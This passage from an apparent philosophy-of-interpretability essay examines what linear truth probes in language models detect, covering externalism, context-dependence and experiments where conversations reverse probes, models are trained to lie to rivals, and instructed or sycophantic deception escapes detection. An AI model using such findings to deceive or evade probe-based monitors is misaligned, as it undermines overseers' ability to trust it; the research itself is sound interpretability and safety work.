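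The more promising replies accept that language isn't fully compositional. Brandom warns against treating languages as more compositional than they are. Jaroslav Peregrin regards compositionality as a method for dividing the meaning of a whole among its parts, not as a description of how anyone puts the meaning together. Brandom has argued that the meaning of a complex sentence can depend on the meanings of all the simpler sentences in the language, including ones that aren't among its parts. Speakers could still work out the meanings of endlessly many new sentences on this view, so the argument from productivity would not rule out inferentialism.

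If every inference contributes to meaning, it also follows that two people who disagree about cows don't mean quite the same thing by "cow", which is harder to accept. For the same reason, further training of a network could slightly change the meaning of many of its representations at once, and a probe's label would be at best approximately right. Schneider avoids this by separating a symbol's identity from its content. According to *The Language of Thought*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she identifies a symbol by its total role in computation, but takes its content to depend on what it refers to. Two people's symbols for cows could then have different roles and still both be about cows.

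### The same activations on another planet

What a symbol refers to may depend on facts outside the thinker. Hilary Putnam argued for this in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) by imagining Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and seas is XYZ, a substance that looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O. A person on Earth and her double on Twin Earth might be alike in every internal respect that matters, but the word "water" refers to H₂O when the person on Earth uses it and to XYZ when her double does. The view that content depends partly on the environment is called externalism.

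If externalism is true, two copies of a network could have the same activations but different beliefs, one about H₂O and the other about XYZ. A probe would give the same output for both, because its only input is the activations. Making the probe more powerful or adding training data would not change this. The same limit applies to dictionaries and to any other method that examines only the inside of a network.

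Chalmers suggests several ways for interpretability researchers to deal with this. They could include facts about the environment in their evidence, although it may be unclear which facts they need, and some may be unknown. They could restrict themselves to narrow content, which depends only on a system's internal states and is therefore the same for both copies. Or they could combine the two, using facts about the environment where they have them and descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" where they don't.

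Narrow content resembles Kaplan's character, since it determines what a thought is about only together with a context. Fodor defended a view of this kind in the 1980s but later came to think that psychology could do without narrow content. Critics doubt that it is really content, because it doesn't by itself determine what would make a belief true. Still, it seems to be enough for many practical purposes. A researcher who wants to know whether a model plans to poison the water supply doesn't need a probe that can rule out XYZ. The model and its users share an environment, so a description like "the clear liquid that comes out of taps here" would be enough to identify the threat.

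Externalism has also led some philosophers to doubt that content can cause anything in a computational mind, because computation responds to syntax inside the head while content depends partly on what is outside. In *Semantic Externalism and the Mechanics of Thought*, Figdor (2008) replies that this argument rests on an assumption about neural structure that we have no good scientific reason to accept.

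### Content from function and use

Even in a single environment, it can be unclear what an internal state represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes this using Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose a state usually occurs when someone sees a dog, but sometimes when they see a horse in poor light. We would like to say that the state means "dog" and is sometimes wrong. But if it means whatever it correlates with, it means "dog, or horse in poor light" and is never wrong. The same question arises for the dictionary entry for the Golden Gate Bridge, which, as Chalmers notes, other bridges can activate. The entry could represent the Golden Gate Bridge and sometimes activate in error, or it could represent a loosely defined group of bridges.

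Fodor's own solution was that the mistakes depend on the correct cases, but not the reverse. Horses cause the "dog" state only because dogs do, whereas dogs would still cause it if horses never did. Ruth Millikan and others hold instead that a state represents what it has the function of tracking, and that it has this function because tracking that thing helped the thinker's ancestors survive.

Networks have no ancestors in this sense, but Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report an argument by Mollo and Millière that training can play the role of evolution. Training selects internal states for their effects, which can give those states functions and so make their activation correct or incorrect. It is less clear what those functions are. Initial training rewards a language model for predicting words, so the entry's function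 might be to track the bridge or only to track text about it. Chalmers considers it a tricky question whether the attitudes of such models are mainly about words or also about the world.

A theory based on history also has to address Donald Davidson's 1987 Swampman thought experiment, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of a person. The copy has no history, so its states have no functions and, on the strictest version of the theory, no content. That version also implies that if randomly generated weights happened to match a trained network's, only the trained network's states would represent anything, even though every probe would work equally well on both. Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's more moderate view that Swampman's states would gain content as he interacted with his surroundings and learned from feedback.

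They also emphasise that content depends on what the rest of the system does with a state. If they are right, interventions and circuit studies show that the network uses a direction and also provide evidence about what it means. But dependence on use can also make content less stable. If later layers use a direction to identify a landmark in travel writing and to mark an engineering example in a textbook, its meaning may differ slightly between the two, even if the same probe detects it in both. Chalmers notes that theories of content based on use handle abstract concepts like addition better than theories based on correlation, but often leave several interpretations open.

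### Syntax without stable content

A spreadsheet formula that multiplies cell B2 by cell C2 might calculate the cost of an order in one company and an employee's pay in another. What the cells stand for depends entirely on how people use the spreadsheet. But the formula has the same parts in the same arrangement in both companies, and the program processes it according to its form. An inner code could work the same way, so context-dependent content doesn't by itself refute an inner syntax. It doesn't challenge the claims about binding and structure-sensitive processing, because these are about the vehicles and how the network processes them. It also doesn't challenge reuse, if reuse means only that the same vehicle occurs in different wholes.

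Context-dependence mainly threatens the idea that representations have stable content, and how serious the threat is depends on the kind of context. Indexicals have a stable character, a rule that determines their content in each context, and a formal language needs nothing more. Externalism allows content to stay the same as long as the environment does. The varied effects of a thought are a threat only if they make up its meaning, as inferentialists believe. Occasion-sensitivity is the most serious threat, because it would mean that no rule determines what a part contributes in a given context.

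If Travis is right about thought, the classical language of thought hypothesis faces a problem even if inner syntax exists. Even the minimal version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires a compositional semantics, in which the parts of an expression contribute predictably to the meaning of the whole. A network could contain structured expressions and process them by their form, yet have no such semantics.

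Separability is in doubt only for labels that leave out the relevant context, as "green" did in the example of the painted leaves. This makes it harder to interpret a probe that fails on a new kind of text. The content may have changed so that the label no longer fits, or the network may encode the same content differently. In the second case, the failure is evidence about the vehicle and not evidence that meaning depends on context.

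## Experiments that change the context around a probe

A truth probe may also fail on a new kind of text because the network no longer accepts the sentence there. Researchers can distinguish this from a wrong label or a different encoding by using the same probe on the same sentence and changing only the text before it. Most such experiments use truth probes because a claim like "sound can travel through a vacuum" is false in every conversation.

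### Relevant and irrelevant premises

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) put premises in front of a statement and measured how a truth probe's output for the statement changed. One example is the question of whether New York has its shortest days in December or June. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter, and each is marked "correct" or "incorrect" in the text. The probe then scores the statement that a given answer is correct.

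Even probes trained without premises were affected by them. In the language model Llama2-7B, one such probe gave right answers an average probability of 0.78 when the text described the premises as correct and 0.59 when it described them as incorrect. For wrong answers, the averages were 0.24 and 0.41. The researchers found no layer where a probe was accurate but unaffected by the premises, and so no sign that the network represents whether an answer is right independently of the context.

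Text that should make no difference also changed the probes' outputs. Replacing the premises with random characters changed this probe's output by about as much, on average, as the real premises did, and unrelated premises had nearly as large an effect. Training the probe on examples with premises roughly halved both effects. These averages ignore whether the output went up or down, so irrelevant text may mostly add noise. Still, if random characters can change a single output this much, it is a poor measure of how strongly the network accepts a statement.

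Schouten and colleagues also asked whether the probe's output depends on how the text labels a premise or on the network's own assessment of it. Suppose the probe gives a statement 0.5 on its own, 0.9 after a supporting premise labelled correct, and 0.6 after the same premise labelled incorrect. The premise labelled correct adds 0.4. If the output depends on the label, the premise labelled incorrect should not raise it, so the increase of 0.1 counts as an error of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. If the output depends on the network's own assessment, the label should make no difference, so the gap of 0.3 counts as an error of 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The two errors cannot both be 0 if the premise labelled correct has any effect.

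On the science questions, probes trained with premises came much closer to treating the text's claims as true (errors of 0.04 to 0.08, against 1.16 to 1.27 by the other standard). On a second dataset, made up of picture descriptions, most of them came closer to ignoring whether the text called a description correct. One probe gave supported statements 0.90 after a "correct" description and 0.81 after an "incorrect" one. But the network never receives the pictures, so it has no independent way to tell which descriptions are accurate. Ignoring the word "incorrect" here looks like a response to the topic, much like the earlier probes' trouble with "not".

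To test whether the direction plays a part in inference, the researchers edited the activations for the premises in Llama2-13B and then scored the conclusion along the same direction. Moving accepted premises towards "false" lowered the probability of the conclusions they supported, by up to about ten percentage points, and raised the probability of the conclusions they contradicted. The direction therefore seems to carry some of the information the network uses to infer conclusions from premises. However, both changes moved the probabilities towards 0.5, so the edit may only have weakened the premises' influence, without making the network treat them as false.

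### Conversations that reverse a truth probe

A whole conversation can have a much larger effect than a premise. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the language model Gemma 3 27B using yes/no questions, half of which had "yes" as the factual answer. They added each answer to the question in turn, recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No", and trained a linear probe to predict whether that answer was factual. Because they supplied both answers, they could also score answers that the model would not have given on its own.

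They summarised the scores for a set of questions as a margin:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big(\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's score before it is converted to a probability, $a_i^+$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^-$ is the other answer. Suppose one question is whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and the probe gives "No" a score of 2 and "Yes" a score of −1. The other question is whether the model is a language model, and the probe gives "Yes" a score of 1 and "No" a score of −1. The margin is 3 + 2 = 5. If a conversation lowers all four scores by 4, the probe classifies every answer as non-factual, but the margin is still 5. If the two answers to each question swap scores instead, the margin is −5. A negative margin therefore means that the probe ranks the wrong answers above the right ones overall, not just that it gives every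 answer a lower score.

Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and to answer every question with the opposite of the real answer. The margin for science questions shrank after this instruction and became negative after two examples of reversed answers. A probe for ethical answers also reversed, as did similar probes on another model, Qwen3 14B.

The probe might have been detecting which answer the model was supposed to give, which in ordinary conversations is usually the factual one. The researchers therefore retrained it on both ordinary and opposite-day examples, always labeling the factual answer as correct. The probe then had to use a direction that didn't reverse when the game reversed the model's answers.

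They then tested the retrained probe in two longer conversations. In one, a chatbot discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The probe still worked on general science questions at the end of both conversations, but its margin became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's own answers changed in the same way. After the chakra conversation, the model answered 95 percent of general questions correctly, but its accuracy on questions about chakras had fallen from 78 percent to zero. The chakra result is clearer because the labels in the consciousness conversation count the model's denial that it is conscious as factual, which is open to dispute.

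The researchers replayed both conversations from existing scripts as if Gemma had written them, but the result was similar when they had the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little. Burns and colleagues' unsupervised method had the same problem. The directions it found often did worse than chance after a conversation, sometimes even on general questions.

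The same intervention can also have different effects at different points in a conversation. In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues added a direction to the activation just before the model answered. With no earlier conversation, this made the model more likely to answer "yes". At the end of the chakra conversation, the same edit made it more likely to answer "no" to questions about chakras. On the consciousness questions, the effect was similar before and after the conversation. Researchers therefore can't assume that an edit tested on short prompts will work the same way later in a conversation. The experiment doesn't show what the direction that reversed in the other experiment does, because it used a different direction.

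### Three readings of a reversed direction

One explanation is that the probe's label is correct, and that after enough talk about chakras the network treats different claims about them as true. The change should then have the effects of a new belief, so the network should reason from the new claims, defend them when someone objects, and keep accepting them when another character starts to speak.

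Alternatively, the direction may always have meant something like "fits the current role" rather than "true". True answers usually fit the role, because developers train chatbots to play an assistant who answers truthfully. On this reading, the scores should reverse whenever the role calls for false answers, and return to normal when the role ends.

The direction's content might also vary with context according to a fixed rule, as the content of "I" does. For example, a high score might always mean "true according to whoever is speaking". On this indexical reading, anyone who knows the rule and the speaker can predict what a high score will mean, and no factor outside the rule should affect the score.

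The role reading and the indexical reading make different predictions about opposite day. An assistant that plays along has to say that sound travels through a vacuum, but its opinion about sound hasn't changed. The probe's output should therefore reverse if the probe means "fits the current role", but not if it means "true according to the speaker". The first probe's output did reverse, which supports the role reading. The retrained probe can't simply mean "fits the current role", because its training included cases where the fitting answer was false. But it could still mean "true according to the speaker", since the speaker's opinion agreed with the facts in all of its training examples.

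Lampinen and colleagues doubt that the model's beliefs changed. When they had it play both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the probe's scores went back and forth with the speaker. In another test, they ended the chakra conversation with a message in which the model criticised its earlier answers, and the margin partly recovered. Beliefs don't normally change with every message. The scores changed much less after science fiction stories, including one about a conscious language model with Gemma's name. This result fits both readings, because a story gives the model no reason to believe its claims, and the model can tell it without speaking as a character who believes them.

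Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested for a change of belief more directly in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical characters such as Darwin, and compared false statements the character would have believed, such as that an invisible aether transmits light, with ones the character would have rejected. When prompted to play a character, the model identified as that character in every test. For all 15 characters, a truth probe scored the falsehoods the character would have believed higher than the others, but still scored them as false. Training the model on 300 answers in character raised the scores of these falsehoods by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. When challenged on these claims, the trained model defended them only 14 percent of the time.

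Training that produced emergent misalignment had a larger effect. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, begins to misbehave in many other areas. After this training, the probe's scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The model defended false claims 56 percent of the time and reasoned from them in 82 percent of tests. This looks much more like a change in what the model treats as true, and it required changing the model's weights.

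It is puzzling that talking about chakras reversed the truth probe but playing Darwin did not. The two experiments used different models, probes and claims, so we can't be sure why. One possible reason is that playing a historical character is an obvious pretence, like telling a story, whereas the chatbot speaks as itself in the chakra conversation. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) applied truth probes that worked well on ordinary statements to controversial ones, and found that their outputs depended on whether the model was playing a liberal or a conservative.

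The indexical reading fits the retrained probe best, but only if the rule is fairly loose. A rule about who is speaking would not explain why random characters changed scores in Schouten and colleagues' experiments. There is also evidence that networks can represent a speaker's view separately from the facts. Schouten and colleagues describe work by Wentao Zhu and others in which linear probes decoded both what a character in a story believed and what was true. If Gemma also represents both, the retrained probe may have picked up the speaker's view instead of the facts.

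### Two targets that one context cannot separate

Jayabahu (2026) shows in *The Truth Was Never Gone* how a probe can end up with the wrong target. In the paper's game, the prompt tells a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite. With allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so training a probe on these examples to predict the true bit produces exactly the same probe as training it to predict the required answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

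With rivals, the required answer is always the opposite of the true bit, so the probe's AUROC scores for the two add up to 1. If the probe ranks a case with a true bit of 1 above a case with a true bit of 0 in 30 percent of pairs, it scores 0.3 for the true bit and 0.7 for the required answer. The same result can therefore look like a bad truth probe or a good probe for the required answer.

Jayabahu rewarded the language model Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, the probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

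The mixed probe can't be computing the bit from the required answer and the listener. The bit equals the answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, and no weighted sum of answer and listener can express that, just as no weighted sum of "mine" and whose turn it is could express "black" in Othello. The activations must therefore contain further information about the true bit.

That might just be a copy of the bit from the prompt. Jayabahu checked this with prompts that did not state the bit, so the model had to work it out by comparing the lengths of two queues. A mixed probe did no better than chance through layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers, which counts against simple copying. But the models lied less consistently in this version. The mixed probe also had about twice as many training examples as the ally probe, and steering the original Gemma model along its direction made at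 most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. So the results show that the bit is still decodable, but they don't show that the model uses this direction when it answers.

Aliasing doesn't determine what a probe will detect. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally probes still ranked the true bit well (0.815 and 0.969). The training examples can't show which of the two targets a probe detects, so we have to test it where the targets differ.

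The same ambiguity affects a study of instructed lying. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) had models judge statements when told to be honest, when told to deceive, and with no special instruction. In all three conditions, linear probes could predict the answer the model was supposed to give. The researchers infer that the factual information survives and that later layers reverse the answer. That may be right, but they trained separate probes for each condition, and under the deceptive instruction the required answer is always the opposite of the truth. Reversing the sign of a probe for one therefore gives a probe for the other, so the probe's accuracy can't show which of them the network encodes.

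### One direction for truth or several

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that networks have several truth directions, rather than the single one we have assumed so far. Some work for many kinds of truth and some for only one. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one of these subjects generally worked on the others. But they did little better than chance at detecting sycophantic lies, where the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert.

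The probes also did poorly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. In these tests a true statement counted as a lie, because the user expected a false one. A probe that detected only literal truth would have an AUROC of 0, and one that detected only what the user expected would have an AUROC of 1. The probes scored around 0.55, so they seem to have responded to neither consistently.

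A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one of them. Two datasets may therefore share a direction even when a probe trained on one transfers poorly to the other, because training on one alone may fail to find that direction. To look for specialised directions, the researchers removed the shared ones from the activations and trained new probes on what remained. Each new probe worked well on its own kind of truth but was close to chance on the others.

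The shared direction may not represent truth. Its training data labelled true statements as honest in most contexts but as lies when the user expected falsehoods, so the direction may stand for a broader idea, doing what is expected. It may also be a blend of specialised directions that the probe combines but the network does not. Steering gives some support for the second possibility. Adding specialised directions to a smaller Llama model slightly increased its preference for correct answers on average, but adding the shared direction slightly reduced it. This is a problem for the view that the network has a single reusable symbol for "true", although the effects were small and the questions tested only factual knowledge.

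Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured how directions change with context in *How Context Shapes Truth*. They told a model to support or refute a statement, with and without a passage about it, and recorded its activation just before it began to answer. For each statement, they subtracted the activation for the false answer from the one for the true answer, and called the result a truth vector. They then measured the angle between the truth vectors with and without the passage:

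$$\theta = \arccos\frac{v_{\text{with}} \cdot v_{\text{without}}}{\|v_{\text{with}}\|\,\|v_{\text{without}}\|}$$

In four models with between 3 and 12 billion parameters, the two vectors were almost perpendicular in early layers. The angle between them shrank considerably in the middle layers, then stayed level or grew again. It was larger for passages that contradicted what a model had learned in training than for passages that agreed with it. Passages also tended to make the truth vector longer, which means the activations for true and false answers were further apart.

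These measurements don't depend on which statements are true. A statement's vector points from "refute" to "support" if the statement is true, and the opposite way if it is false. Swapping a statement's true/false label therefore reverses both vectors in the formula, which leaves the angle between them and the ratio of their lengths unchanged. So Adarsh and colleagues measured how context changes a model's preparation to support or refute a statement, and that preparation may or may not involve the statement's truth.

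The angle between two probes' directions can also be a poor guide to whether a probe will work in a new context. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary angle accounted for only 56 percent of the variation in how well one probe worked on the other's data, while a measure that gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot accounted for 98 percent. Two probes can point in very different directions and still give similar scores if they differ mainly along directions in which the activations vary little.

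### Choosing contexts where the candidates disagree

To find out what a probe detects, researchers can list the plausible meanings of its direction and then look for contexts in which those meanings predict different scores. For the retrained probe on Gemma, we could compare three candidates. The table shows whether each one predicts a high or a low score for a factual answer about chakras:

| Context | "True" | "The answer the model should give" | "True according to the speaker" |
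|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | High | High | High |
| Assistant on opposite day | High | Low | High |
| Believer in chakras | High | Low | Low |
| Believer on opposite day | High | High | Low |

An ordinary probe is trained only on the top row, where all three interpretations give the same labels. Adding opposite day rules out "the answer the model should give", but the other two still give the same labels. They first differ when the speaker sincerely believes something false, as in the chakra conversation, and there the probe did not behave like a truth probe. The last row would be a useful test because the believer has to give the factual answer but doesn't accept it. A high probe score there would also count against "true according to the speaker".

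A probe that fails to track truth may still track a model's beliefs. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models answer questions and then judge whether their answers were correct. Lu trained directions to separate right from wrong answers in one subject, either maths or films, and tested them in the other subject on right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. In all eight comparisons, the wrong but endorsed answers tended to score higher, although the training labels contained nothing about what the model endorsed. This is the pattern to expect from a detector for beliefs, which should follow the model's judgement even when the model is wrong. A detector for factual errors should produce the opposite pattern. Lu kept only cases in which the model was confident in its judgement, so the pattern may be weaker when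 the model is less confident.

The candidates for what a probe detects can also differ between models. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe on whether a model's first answer to a question was correct, then applied it unchanged after the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the score rose when the model switched to the correct answer, but it also rose nearly every time the user merely asked again and the model repeated a wrong answer. The probe seemed to detect whether the model was keeping to an answer rather than whether the answer was true. This pattern did not hold up on new questions in four other models.

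Retraining a probe for each context can itself create differences, so it is important to use the same probe throughout. Jayabahu compared 14 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals, all given to the same Llama model. When he trained a new ally probe for each version, the AUROC scores for rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. With one fixed probe, they ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. In one version, both probes were perfectly accurate on allies, but on rivals the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one scored 0.986. A fixed probe isn't always better, though. In one model, the direction for a stated bit fell below chance when the model had to infer the bit, but a newly trained probe could still decode it.

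Before researchers can label the examples, they must also decide whether "true" means factually correct or supported by the context. When a passage contains a false claim, a faithful summary repeats it, and Bao and colleagues point out that such a summary is well grounded in its context but factually wrong. A probe can't be right about that summary by both standards, and more training data won't settle which one researchers mean.

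Even carefully chosen contexts rule out only the meanings that someone has thought of. The test also requires examples with known answers from the contexts that matter, and these are hardest to get for deception. Jayabahu notes that training a probe on both honest and deceptive behaviour requires labelled examples of deception, which people may not have if they are monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving.
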